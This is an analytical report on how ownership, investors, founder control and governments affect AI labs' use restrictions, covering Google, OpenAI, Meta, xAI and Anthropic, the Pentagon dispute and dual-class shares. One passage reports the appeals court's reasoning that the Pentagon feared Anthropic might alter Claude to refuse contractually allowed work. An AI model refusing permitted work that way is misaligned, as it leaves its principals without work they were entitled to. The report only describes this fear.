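Among the listed companies, those with more mutual fund ownership and larger boards emitted less. This modestly supports the idea that investors restrain companies, although funds may simply prefer cleaner ones. Shive and Forster also found higher emissions at companies whose share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news, which suggests that pressure for short-term results contributes to emissions.

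Short-term pressure could matter a lot for restrictions, because the profit from a new contract arrives within months while a lawsuit may take years. *Public versus Private Firms* (2018) reports that earlier research found that listed companies invest less than private ones and suggested that this was because investors prefer quick earnings. In principle, a lab's share price should fall as soon as it takes on a future liability, but only if investors can see the liability. Enforcement of a restriction is much harder for them to see than its wording, so short-term pressure is more likely to weaken the enforcement.

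Managers' pay may add to this pressure. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) uses opioid marketing as an example of a profitable practice whose harm to society far exceeds the company's legal liability. Owners who find it expensive to monitor managers tend to pay them for performance, which the paper links to more socially harmful production. AI labs paid staff in shares long before any of them listed, so the incentive isn't new.

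### Selling shares in protest

An investor who dislikes what a lab does can also sell its shares. This could lower the share price and so raise the lab's cost of capital (the return it must offer investors to raise money). Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate the size of this effect. It depends on how much money the boycotting investors have, how many companies they boycott, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. If the shares move closely with the market, other investors will readily buy what the boycotters sell, and the price will hardly change.

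Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. On those figures, their boycott raises those companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). If that applied to the $93.5 billion of shares in Anthropic's offering, investors would want about $4 million more a year in returns. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* puts the effect at 8 basis points even on a trade group's much higher estimate of ethical investing, which would be about $75 million a year on the same shares. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that protesters would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found little change in prices when companies entered or left a large social index.

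Some studies find a much larger effect. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites research in which companies with markedly worse environmental and social scores had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6% a year. That is hundreds of times the first estimate and would be a real penalty for a company that needs to raise money. But investors may want higher returns from such companies because they expect lawsuits or new regulation, in which case the penalty belongs in L and has little to do with protest. The small price changes around the social index are more consistent with Berk and van Binsbergen's explanation.

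Their estimate may be somewhat too low for a specialist AI lab, because investors have few similar companies to choose from. Even so, a small group of investors selling in protest would struggle to move the share price of a company this large, and they would give their votes to buyers who probably care less about the issue.

Investors have more influence when a company is selling new shares. Berk and van Binsbergen think that refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little, since someone else will fund it. But they think investors who accept a lower return can fund something that would not otherwise happen. For example, an investor could buy new shares in a lab on condition that it keeps an expensive restriction. However, replacement money is limited, as OpenAI found when it cut its latest funding target, so a large investor could also insist that a lab drop a restriction.

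## What happened to restrictions when money or governments pushed against them

Between January 2024 and February 2026, two publicly traded companies, Google and Meta, and two private ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, each loosened a use restriction or a safety commitment. xAI accepted the US military's terms with hardly any limits of its own. Anthropic also refused to loosen two restrictions, and the US government tried to punish it for refusing.

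### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its pledge because of its employees. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and a few resigned. Managers told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Google decided not to renew it, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles. He listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He also said Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

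Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI lab, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained in a blog post that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer names weapons or surveillance as uses it will refuse. The change counts as a weakening under the wording test, and it left outsiders without a specific promise to hold the company to.

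Money was a plausible motive. In 2022 the Pentagon had chosen Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion combined, a thousand times the figure Google's staff had heard for Maven. The share price is not good evidence of what investors thought of the change, because Alphabet published its quarterly results the same day. Its shares fell about 7% the next day, which analysts attributed to slower cloud growth and heavy spending plans.

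Employees objected less visibly the second time. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon a year later, more than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on military use of Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026). That was a small fraction of the number who had signed the Maven letter.

### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI had made a similar change while private and under the control of a non-profit board. Until January 2024 its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. *The Intercept* noticed that a new version left out those words, though it still forbade customers to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer, more general rules, and that some national security work suited its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

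Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama models under a licence that forbids military use. In November 2024 it kept the ban but exempted American defence agencies and their contractors, arguing that openly available American models should become the world standard, ahead of Chinese ones. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Meta called that use unauthorised but could do little about it, so the ban had mainly stopped people who obey licences, including the US military. Shareholder pressure for sales is unlikely to explain the exemption, because Meta gives Llama away and the exemption brought it little direct revenue.

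xAI had less to give up. Its acceptable use policy forbids things like helping to make weapons of mass destruction, but it has no general ban on military work. In February 2026, when xAI belonged to the still-private SpaceX, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok models on classified systems for any lawful purpose. Anthropic was refusing the same terms that month.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

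Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). It had already relaxed its usual terms for national security customers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that the company kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

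*Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) traces the conflict to at least early December 2025, when Amodei had a tense meeting with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February 2026 he gave Amodei three days to accept the language.

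Amodei refused on 26 February, giving a different kind of reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's models are too unreliable and proper safeguards don't exist. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable. Anthropic may therefore drop the limit on weapons as its models improve, whoever owns its shares.

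Defence officials said the limits were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal. Amodei's example of purchased data is a good rebuttal on surveillance. If the officials were right, the limits would not have ruled out anything the Pentagon could legally do, so the dispute was probably also about whether a supplier should have any say in how the military uses its product.

The Pentagon had threatened to stop using Claude and to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. It had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

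### The designation and the court cases

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work. Altman said that the deal also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon already reflected these principles "in law and policy". The Pentagon may have given OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic, or OpenAI's limits may have relied on existing law, in which case they placed few new restrictions on the Pentagon.

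The formal notice, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the notice covered Claude only where customers used it as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. Two days later the Pentagon ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Lin (2026) said the Pentagon could lawfully switch from Claude to other suppliers.

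Lin ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she described the government's record of its reasons as "slim". *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports her finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. She saw no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

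The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered essential and the contract allowed. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and keep it out of defence contracts, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

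On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

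Winning in court would remove the label, but the Pentagon still wouldn't have to buy anything. A lab that sues a government over a restriction can at best escape the penalty.

### Business lost and gained

The contract was worth roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). Anthropic told the court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). That would be at least ten times the value of the contract.

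In the investor's calculation, the extra profit from dropping the restrictions (P) was at first what Anthropic could earn from a $200 million contract. The government then threatened the company's other business, which added billions to P because dropping the restrictions would also avoid those losses. No ordinary customer can do this, so a restriction that costs little to keep under commercial pressure may cost far more when a government objects.

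The State Department switched to OpenAI within days. The Pentagon said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by mid-June. Private customers reacted less. The arms maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one supplier, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence, according to Fortune (2026).

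In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's newest models. The company switched them off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. It is unclear whether Anthropic's earlier dispute with the government contributed to the restrictions. In its prospectus, Anthropic cited both episodes as government actions that could hurt its business and warned of possible "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

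Despite these losses, the refusal made Anthropic popular. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and the company reported a record day for new users. By early March its revenue was running at about $19 billion a year, up from $14 billion a few weeks before, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reported that the figure had reached $47 billion by the time Anthropic filed for its listing, and that its valuation had risen from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May.

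The refusal probably explains little of this growth. Businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and they were buying tools for programming and office work before the dispute began. But the figures show that the designation had not crippled the company, as some of its investors had feared it would.

### What Anthropic's investors did

Anthropic had more than 270 investors. Two listed companies each held at least 10% of its stock, as Anthropic (2026) disclosed to the appeals court.

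Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplied it with chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up at a meeting with Hegseth, according to Albergotti. Amazon also sells cloud services to the Pentagon, so it had its own contracts to protect. Other large investors said nothing in public. One told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the situation, and another said Anthropic had asked for silence, so their silence is poor evidence that they disapproved.

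Investors were more active in private. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Reuters reported that these talks were about avoiding a ban on Claude at every Pentagon contractor. Investors told the company they supported it but wanted a settlement. Some blamed Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to express concern about the designation, without naming Anthropic.

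Some investors also thought Amodei could no longer give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his stance. They were evidently considering the risk that staff would leave.

Mathews spoke to six people who had invested in Anthropic and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the two limits but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital had published an essay supporting Amodei. The sample is small, and the largest investors, whose opinions matter most, generally spoke anonymously or not at all.

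Neither Reuters nor Mathews describes an investor demanding that Anthropic drop the two limits. Investors who wanted a more diplomatic approach partly got one. On 5 March, Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute and offered the military Claude at nominal cost while it changed suppliers. He may have done this for other reasons, such as the coming lawsuit, and he kept both limits.

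Public shareholders who want looser restrictions have left less of a record. The proposals on surveillance and military sales at Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir and Alphabet all asked for more scrutiny or tighter limits. JLens came closest to pushing the other way when it campaigned against the human rights proposal that Microsoft's shareholders rejected in 2025. Investors who favour military sales rarely need a proposal, because managers usually want the same contracts.

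### Anthropic's promise to pause

On the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company had promised to pause developing and releasing more capable models if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, but the new version dropped that promise.

Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the careful ones would fall behind (announcement quoted in Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It had hoped that its policy would help the industry agree on the risks, but that had not happened. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member defended responding more flexibly instead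 of "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Semafor reported.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do.

Critics saw Anthropic as abandoning its best-known commitment just as it was becoming inconvenient. PC Gamer called the commitment Anthropic's "defining safety promise". Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was more sympathetic. He told *TIME* that the change was understandable, but he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

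A pause by one lab might achieve little if its rivals carried on, and better reports could improve enforcement by giving outsiders more to check. But a promise to stop regardless of competitors matters most when competitors do not stop, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when they had not stopped. The change clearly weakened the commitment on the wording test.

The policy has also been easy to revise. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the twenty months to May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. Some of these revisions may have been minor, but Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, even though changes required board approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

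The Pentagon probably did not cause this revision, despite the timing. The promise concerned when to stop building more capable models, and dropping it did nothing to satisfy Hegseth. Anthropic did not mention investors among its reasons either, but it had recently raised $30 billion from them and had an obvious financial reason to keep training.

### Comparing listed and private companies

These cases don't show that listed companies loosened restrictions more readily than private ones. Google and Meta were listed when they loosened theirs, while OpenAI and Anthropic were private. Most of them gave competition, often with China, as a reason, and the US military wanted these companies' models throughout the period. Even a fairly large effect of public ownership could go unnoticed in so few cases when every company faces the same pressures.

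Google and Meta are also poor examples of shareholder power because their founders control the votes. Microsoft has no controlling founder, and in the same period it tightened enforcement against one military customer, mostly because of journalists and employees. One case isn't enough to show whether dispersed owners make a company stricter.

A few cases can still disprove sweeping claims. OpenAI changed its policy and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which shows that a lab can weaken its commitments without public shareholders. Anthropic's refusal shows that a private lab can resist a government even when investors are nervous. A listed lab might have done the same, particularly if its founders controlled the votes and the contract was worth about 1% of its revenue, but its shares would probably have fallen on the day of the designation.

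Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public-benefit duties, and mentioned the Pentagon dispute as a reminder of those duties. The company went public two months after losing in the Washington appeals court, and its share sale was still the largest on record. Many investors were therefore willing to own a company that had defied the Pentagon, though they might have paid more without the dispute.

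Comparing one lab before and after it goes public would be fairer than comparing Google with OpenAI. Anthropic's listing now makes that possible, but by early December 2026 the company had been public for barely two weeks.

| Company and date | Ownership at the time | Change | Stated reason | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018 | Listed, founders control votes | Pledged not to build AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Responsible development of AI | Employees |
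| OpenAI, January 2024 | Private, under a non-profit board | Removed blanket ban on military use | Clearer rules; some security work suits its mission | No known public campaign |
| Meta, November 2024 | Listed, founder controls votes | Exempted US defence users from Llama's military ban | American leadership in open models | No known shareholder campaign |
| Google, February 2025 | Listed, founders control votes | Removed weapons and surveillance pledge | Global competition; national security | No known shareholder campaign |
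| xAI, February 2026 | Private, owned by SpaceX | Accepted any lawful military use on classified systems | – | Pentagon |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Private | Dropped promise to pause development | Pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace | Competition; no known investor demand |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Private | Kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Democratic values; unreliable models | Pentagon pressed to remove them; some investors wanted a settlement |

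## Founder control through dual-class shares

Some shares in Google and Meta carry more votes than others. This dual-class structure lets the founders control the votes at companies that mostly belong to other people. The public typically buys shares with one vote each, while the founder keeps shares with ten. Both kinds usually have the same claim on profits, so a founder can sell most of the company and still decide who runs it.

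### How a small stake becomes a majority

If each high-vote share carries k votes, then:

founder's share of votes = (founder's one-vote shares + k × founder's high-vote shares) ÷ (all one-vote shares + k × all high-vote shares)

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 5,823.7 million Class A shares with one vote each and 835.8 million Class B shares with ten votes each, for a total of 14,181.5 million votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own 748 million Class B shares and almost no Class A shares. This gives them about 7,480 million votes, or 52.7% of the total.

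Alphabet also has about 5,456 million Class C shares, which carry no votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). When these are included, the founders' Class B shares make up only 6.2% of the company. The founders' full stake is larger because they also own Class C shares. Brin had about 360 million of them in February, according to Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), and his total holdings give him 25.3% of the votes and about 5.9% of all shares. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which dilutes the founders' claim on profits but not their votes.

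Suppose a founder owns all the high-vote shares and no others, and these carry k votes each and make up a fraction b of the voting shares. The founder outvotes everyone else if k × b > 1 − b, which means b must exceed 1 ÷ (k + 1). With ten votes a share, that is one eleventh, or 9.1%. If 45% of a company's shares carry no votes, as at Alphabet, about 5% of the whole company is enough. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than the minimum at Meta, with 61% of the votes on roughly 13% of the shares, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

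### Why a majority of outsiders can lose

If a founder casts a fraction v of the votes, all against a proposal, it passes only if more than 50% ÷ (1 − v) of the other votes support it. That threshold is 62.5% if the founder casts 20% of the votes, and 83% if the founder casts 40%. If the founder casts more than half, the proposal fails even if all the other votes support it. At Meta's meeting in May 2026, Zuckerberg had about 69% of the votes cast, so a proposal he opposed could win at most about 31%.

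The table gives some results from 2026. The totals come from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and the account of Alphabet's meeting. Mr. CorpGov estimated support at Meta without Zuckerberg's votes in *Meta AGM Results*. Alphabet's outside support is a range because people other than the two founders own some Class B shares. The lower figure excludes only Page's and Brin's votes, and the higher one excludes all Class B votes. All the estimates assume that the excluded votes went against the proposal.

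| Company and request | Total support | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 79–96% |
| Meta: report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 33% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 31–38% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 23–29% |
| Meta: data protection study of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
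| Meta: report on human rights due diligence | 4.2% | 14% |

The founders overrode a large outside majority on voting rights, but the proposals on AI and human rights would have failed even under equal voting. A human rights-related proposal at Meta in 2025 would also have failed, although it won more than 46% of independent votes by the sponsors' calculation in a filing from ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious investors. Campaigners who blame founder control for these defeats are therefore mostly wrong about the immediate cause, though a board that faced real elections might negotiate with a third of its shareholders instead of ignoring them.

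Founder control also makes it harder to keep an issue on the ballot. After a first attempt, a proposal needs 5% of the vote to be refiled, which at Meta takes about 16% of the outside vote. The human rights proposal fell just short. After three attempts the threshold is 25%, which takes about 80% of the outside vote.

Voting against directors doesn't help either. John Elkann, a Meta director who attended fewer than 75% of meetings in 2025, kept his seat with 82.7% of the vote. Without Zuckerberg's votes he would have had 44.6%.

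### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause turns high-vote shares into ordinary ones on a fixed date or after a particular event. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large owners, wants companies to give all shares equal votes within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders agrees to an extension. It set out this position in a letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). The equal-vote proposals at Meta and Alphabet suggested a similar seven-year phase-out.

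SpaceX's dual-class structure has no time limit. Its high-vote shares carry ten votes each and generally convert to ordinary one-vote shares when their owner transfers them, except to relatives and certain related entities. These conversions can concentrate control for a while, because when one insider sells, the remaining insiders hold a larger percentage of the votes.

A sunset clause on dual-class shares would let outside shareholders replace a board for keeping an expensive use restriction or for dropping one. Which power matters more depends on whether those shareholders are stricter than the founder. The 2026 votes give little reason to think they are, since most outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet rejected even requests for reports. Investors who want both equal votes and tighter restrictions might therefore find that winning equal votes doesn't tighten the restrictions.

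### Elon Musk's control of SpaceX

xAI's owner has gone further than Alphabet or Meta in limiting what public shareholders can do. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk would hold 82.3% of the votes after the offering if the banks bought all the extra shares available to them, which they did. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, put his share of the company's cash flows at about 42%.

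Musk's Class B shares give him two further protections. Class B holders separately elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. The law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this arrangement "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because a board can usually dismiss its chief executive. Nasdaq's rules also excuse companies with a controlling shareholder from having a majority of independent directors, and SpaceX said it would use some of the exemptions for such companies.

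SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and its bylaws adopt the state's new limits on shareholder proposals. The prospectus lists only the 3% ownership test, which meant a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price, and omits the cheaper $1 million alternative. A proposal's sponsor must also solicit holders of 67% of the votes, which is impossible without including Musk because everyone else has less than 18% between them. Director nominations are exempt from these limits, but Musk's votes decide the elections.

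The bylaws set the same 3% minimum for a derivative suit. A federal court has enforced a similar threshold at another Texas company. A shareholder who meets the minimum must still overcome a legal presumption that the directors acted properly and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A decision to sell AI to an army for lawful purposes would almost never fall into one of these categories.

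Other suits, including claims that SpaceX misled investors, must go to the Texas Business Court, a state court that opened in 2024. If another court issues a final ruling that a dispute doesn't belong there, the dispute goes to binding arbitration. If arbitration is also unavailable, it goes to the federal court in Houston and, failing that, to the local state courts. Shareholders give up jury trials and class actions in all of these venues. Losing class actions matters most to small investors, because few people will pay for a lawyer on their own to recover $2,000. SpaceX warns in the prospectus that a claim could cost a shareholder more than they recover.

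The effect of the arbitration clause is less clear. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) objected that arbitration removes the right to appeal. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* reads the bylaws as letting courts review an award as fully as an ordinary Texas judgment, and argues that the real purpose is to stop class actions. That interpretation is more convincing because of the details the article gives.

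Courts may still strike down some of these provisions. Federal law reserves many securities claims for federal courts, and SpaceX admits that its argument for sending them to a state court is untested. There is also very little case law on whether a company can ban class actions outside arbitration, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). In September 2025, the SEC stopped treating mandatory arbitration clauses as an obstacle to listing, which cleared the way for SpaceX's. Delaware has since prohibited such clauses for disputes about a company's internal affairs, so Delaware companies such as Meta and Anthropic could not simply copy SpaceX.

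### What an objector to xAI's policies can still do

A SpaceX shareholder who dislikes xAI's agreement to any lawful military use of its models has few formal options. From June 2027, someone who bought enough shares in the offering could try to file a proposal under the federal rule, if the rule survives until then and overrides the Texas limits. If the proposal reached the ballot, Musk could defeat it alone, so the vote would mainly show what the other shareholders thought.

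A very large fund, or a group of such funds, could reach the 3% threshold and would have more influence in private talks. A shareholder could also bring an individual securities suit if xAI made a false statement about how it enforces its rules, but not if xAI accurately described a policy the shareholder dislikes.

The remaining option is to sell, or not to buy in the first place. Epstein's *Public Company, Private Control* reports that SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda gave this advice to people who objected to SpaceX's governance. Musk has reason to care about the share price. On his 42% stake, a 10% drop from the offering valuation of $1.77 trillion would cost him about $74 billion on paper. But protest sales rarely move prices much, and a fund that tracks an index containing SpaceX can't sell its shares without departing from the index. Investors would have more leverage if SpaceX needed to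 sell new shares.

### How common the structure is and how it performs

When Google went public in 2004, only 3 of that year's 61 US technology listings had more than one class of shares. In 2025, 15 of 31 did, according to Ritter's dataset *Initial Public Offerings* (2026). Across all industries, 41% of the companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% since 1980. Adams and Ferreira put the 2025 figure at about 35%, using a sample that excludes some companies with a special partnership structure.

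Dual-class technology companies that listed between 1980 and 2024 returned 42.7% on average over their first three years, measured from the end of the first trading day, compared with 19.7% for single-class ones. The dual-class group beat companies of similar size and valuation by 18.6 percentage points, while the single-class group trailed them by 2.4. Outside technology, dual-class companies trailed by 12.1 points and single-class companies by 13.8.

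These averages don't show that unequal votes improve performance. Founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control because investors want the shares anyway. Also, about a fifth of the single-class technology companies listed in 1999 or 2000, just before the dot-com crash, compared with about an eighth of the dual-class ones. The comparison with similar companies probably corrects for only part of these differences. Adams and Ferreira conclude from their review of the research that the effect on company value is unsettled. They also find no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer.

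Direct evidence on social or environmental conduct is scarce. Shive and Forster's comparison of pollution at listed and private companies is weak evidence about a listed company controlled by one founder.

### Keeping a costly restriction or dropping it

Founder control can protect a restriction because the founder decides whether to keep it but pays only part of the cost. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a restriction reduces a company's value by $150 million. A founder with Brin's 5.9% stake would lose about $9 million, and one with Musk's larger stake would lose $63 million. Either man could easily afford his loss. The other shareholders would lose the rest, but if they objected, they could not replace the board or force a sale to someone who would drop the restriction.

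The same gap between control and ownership makes it easier for a founder to drop a restriction for reasons unrelated to the company's interests. A founder who owns several businesses might drop one to please a government that buys from all of them. If that drove away one company's staff and customers, its other shareholders would bear much of the loss. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that Musk's interests in his other companies may conflict with those of its shareholders. There is no evidence that such a conflict explains xAI's deal with the Pentagon, but shareholders would have little power to stop a deal that did result from one.

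Google's history supports both the view that founder control protects restrictions and the view that it weakens them. Page and Brin controlled Alphabet's votes when Google adopted its weapons pledge in 2018 and when it dropped the pledge in 2025, so the share structure can't explain the change. By 2025, employee pressure had weakened and military contracts had become much larger. Founder control let management respond to employee pressure or to the contracts without worrying about a shareholder revolt.

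On the repeal test, founder control protects a restriction against investors but not against the founder, who can drop it without anyone else's agreement. The protection also lasts only as long as the founder keeps control. SpaceX notes that if Musk sold enough of his Class B shares, another holder could gain the power to choose most of the board. Some of the theory Adams and Ferreira review suggests that separating votes from ownership can make such changes of control easier, because a buyer needs fewer shares.

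Whether a founder-controlled lab keeps a restriction therefore depends mainly on how strongly the founder believes in it, what else the founder wants from the customer asking for an exception, and whether anyone besides the shareholders can resist. Employees can threaten to leave, as Google's did in 2018, but that works only while they are hard to replace. A body with its own power over the board could resist for longer. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of votes on general matters, but they don't choose most of its directors.

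## Trusts and foundations that choose the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI's. Both are mission guardians, which are supposed to hold a company to its stated purpose when that purpose conflicts with profit. A guardian could protect a use restriction from public shareholders and, unlike special founder shares, from the founders too. But a guardian that chooses directors doesn't directly decide what customers may do with a model, and other people may be able to overrule it.

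### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic sold the public Class A shares, which each carry one vote and a claim on profits. Together they carry only 49.9% of the votes on general matters, however many of them exist. These matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

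A single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold through a jointly owned company, carries the other 50.1%. The share has no claim on profits, and selling more Class A shares does not dilute it. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, two people familiar with the plan said the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

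The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, roughly 10% of the company in total, which brings their share of the general vote to at least about 55%. If keeping a restriction lowered Anthropic's value by $150 million, as in the earlier invented example, they would lose about $15 million between them. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which should make them care even less about a loss of that size.

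Class T also consists of one share, which the LTBT holds. The share has no expiry date and lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it carries no vote on general matters and no claim on profits.

Class N shares have a claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. Anthropic's business partners hold most of them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4%, before counting the extra shares the banks bought. Together they own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no say in its elections. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A, but the buyer gets only part of the same 49.9%. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company, in Class N shares, into its own Public Benefit Fund.

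Some Class N holders are also suppliers, and their contracts with Anthropic govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no claim on profits and carry votes on only a few matters. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes these as "specified protections". These protections may matter if someone wants to overrule the trust.

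### If the founders disagree or leave

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the outcome. Public shareholders therefore have their best chance of deciding a vote at Anthropic when the founders deadlock, though founders and employees could also vote any Class A shares they own.

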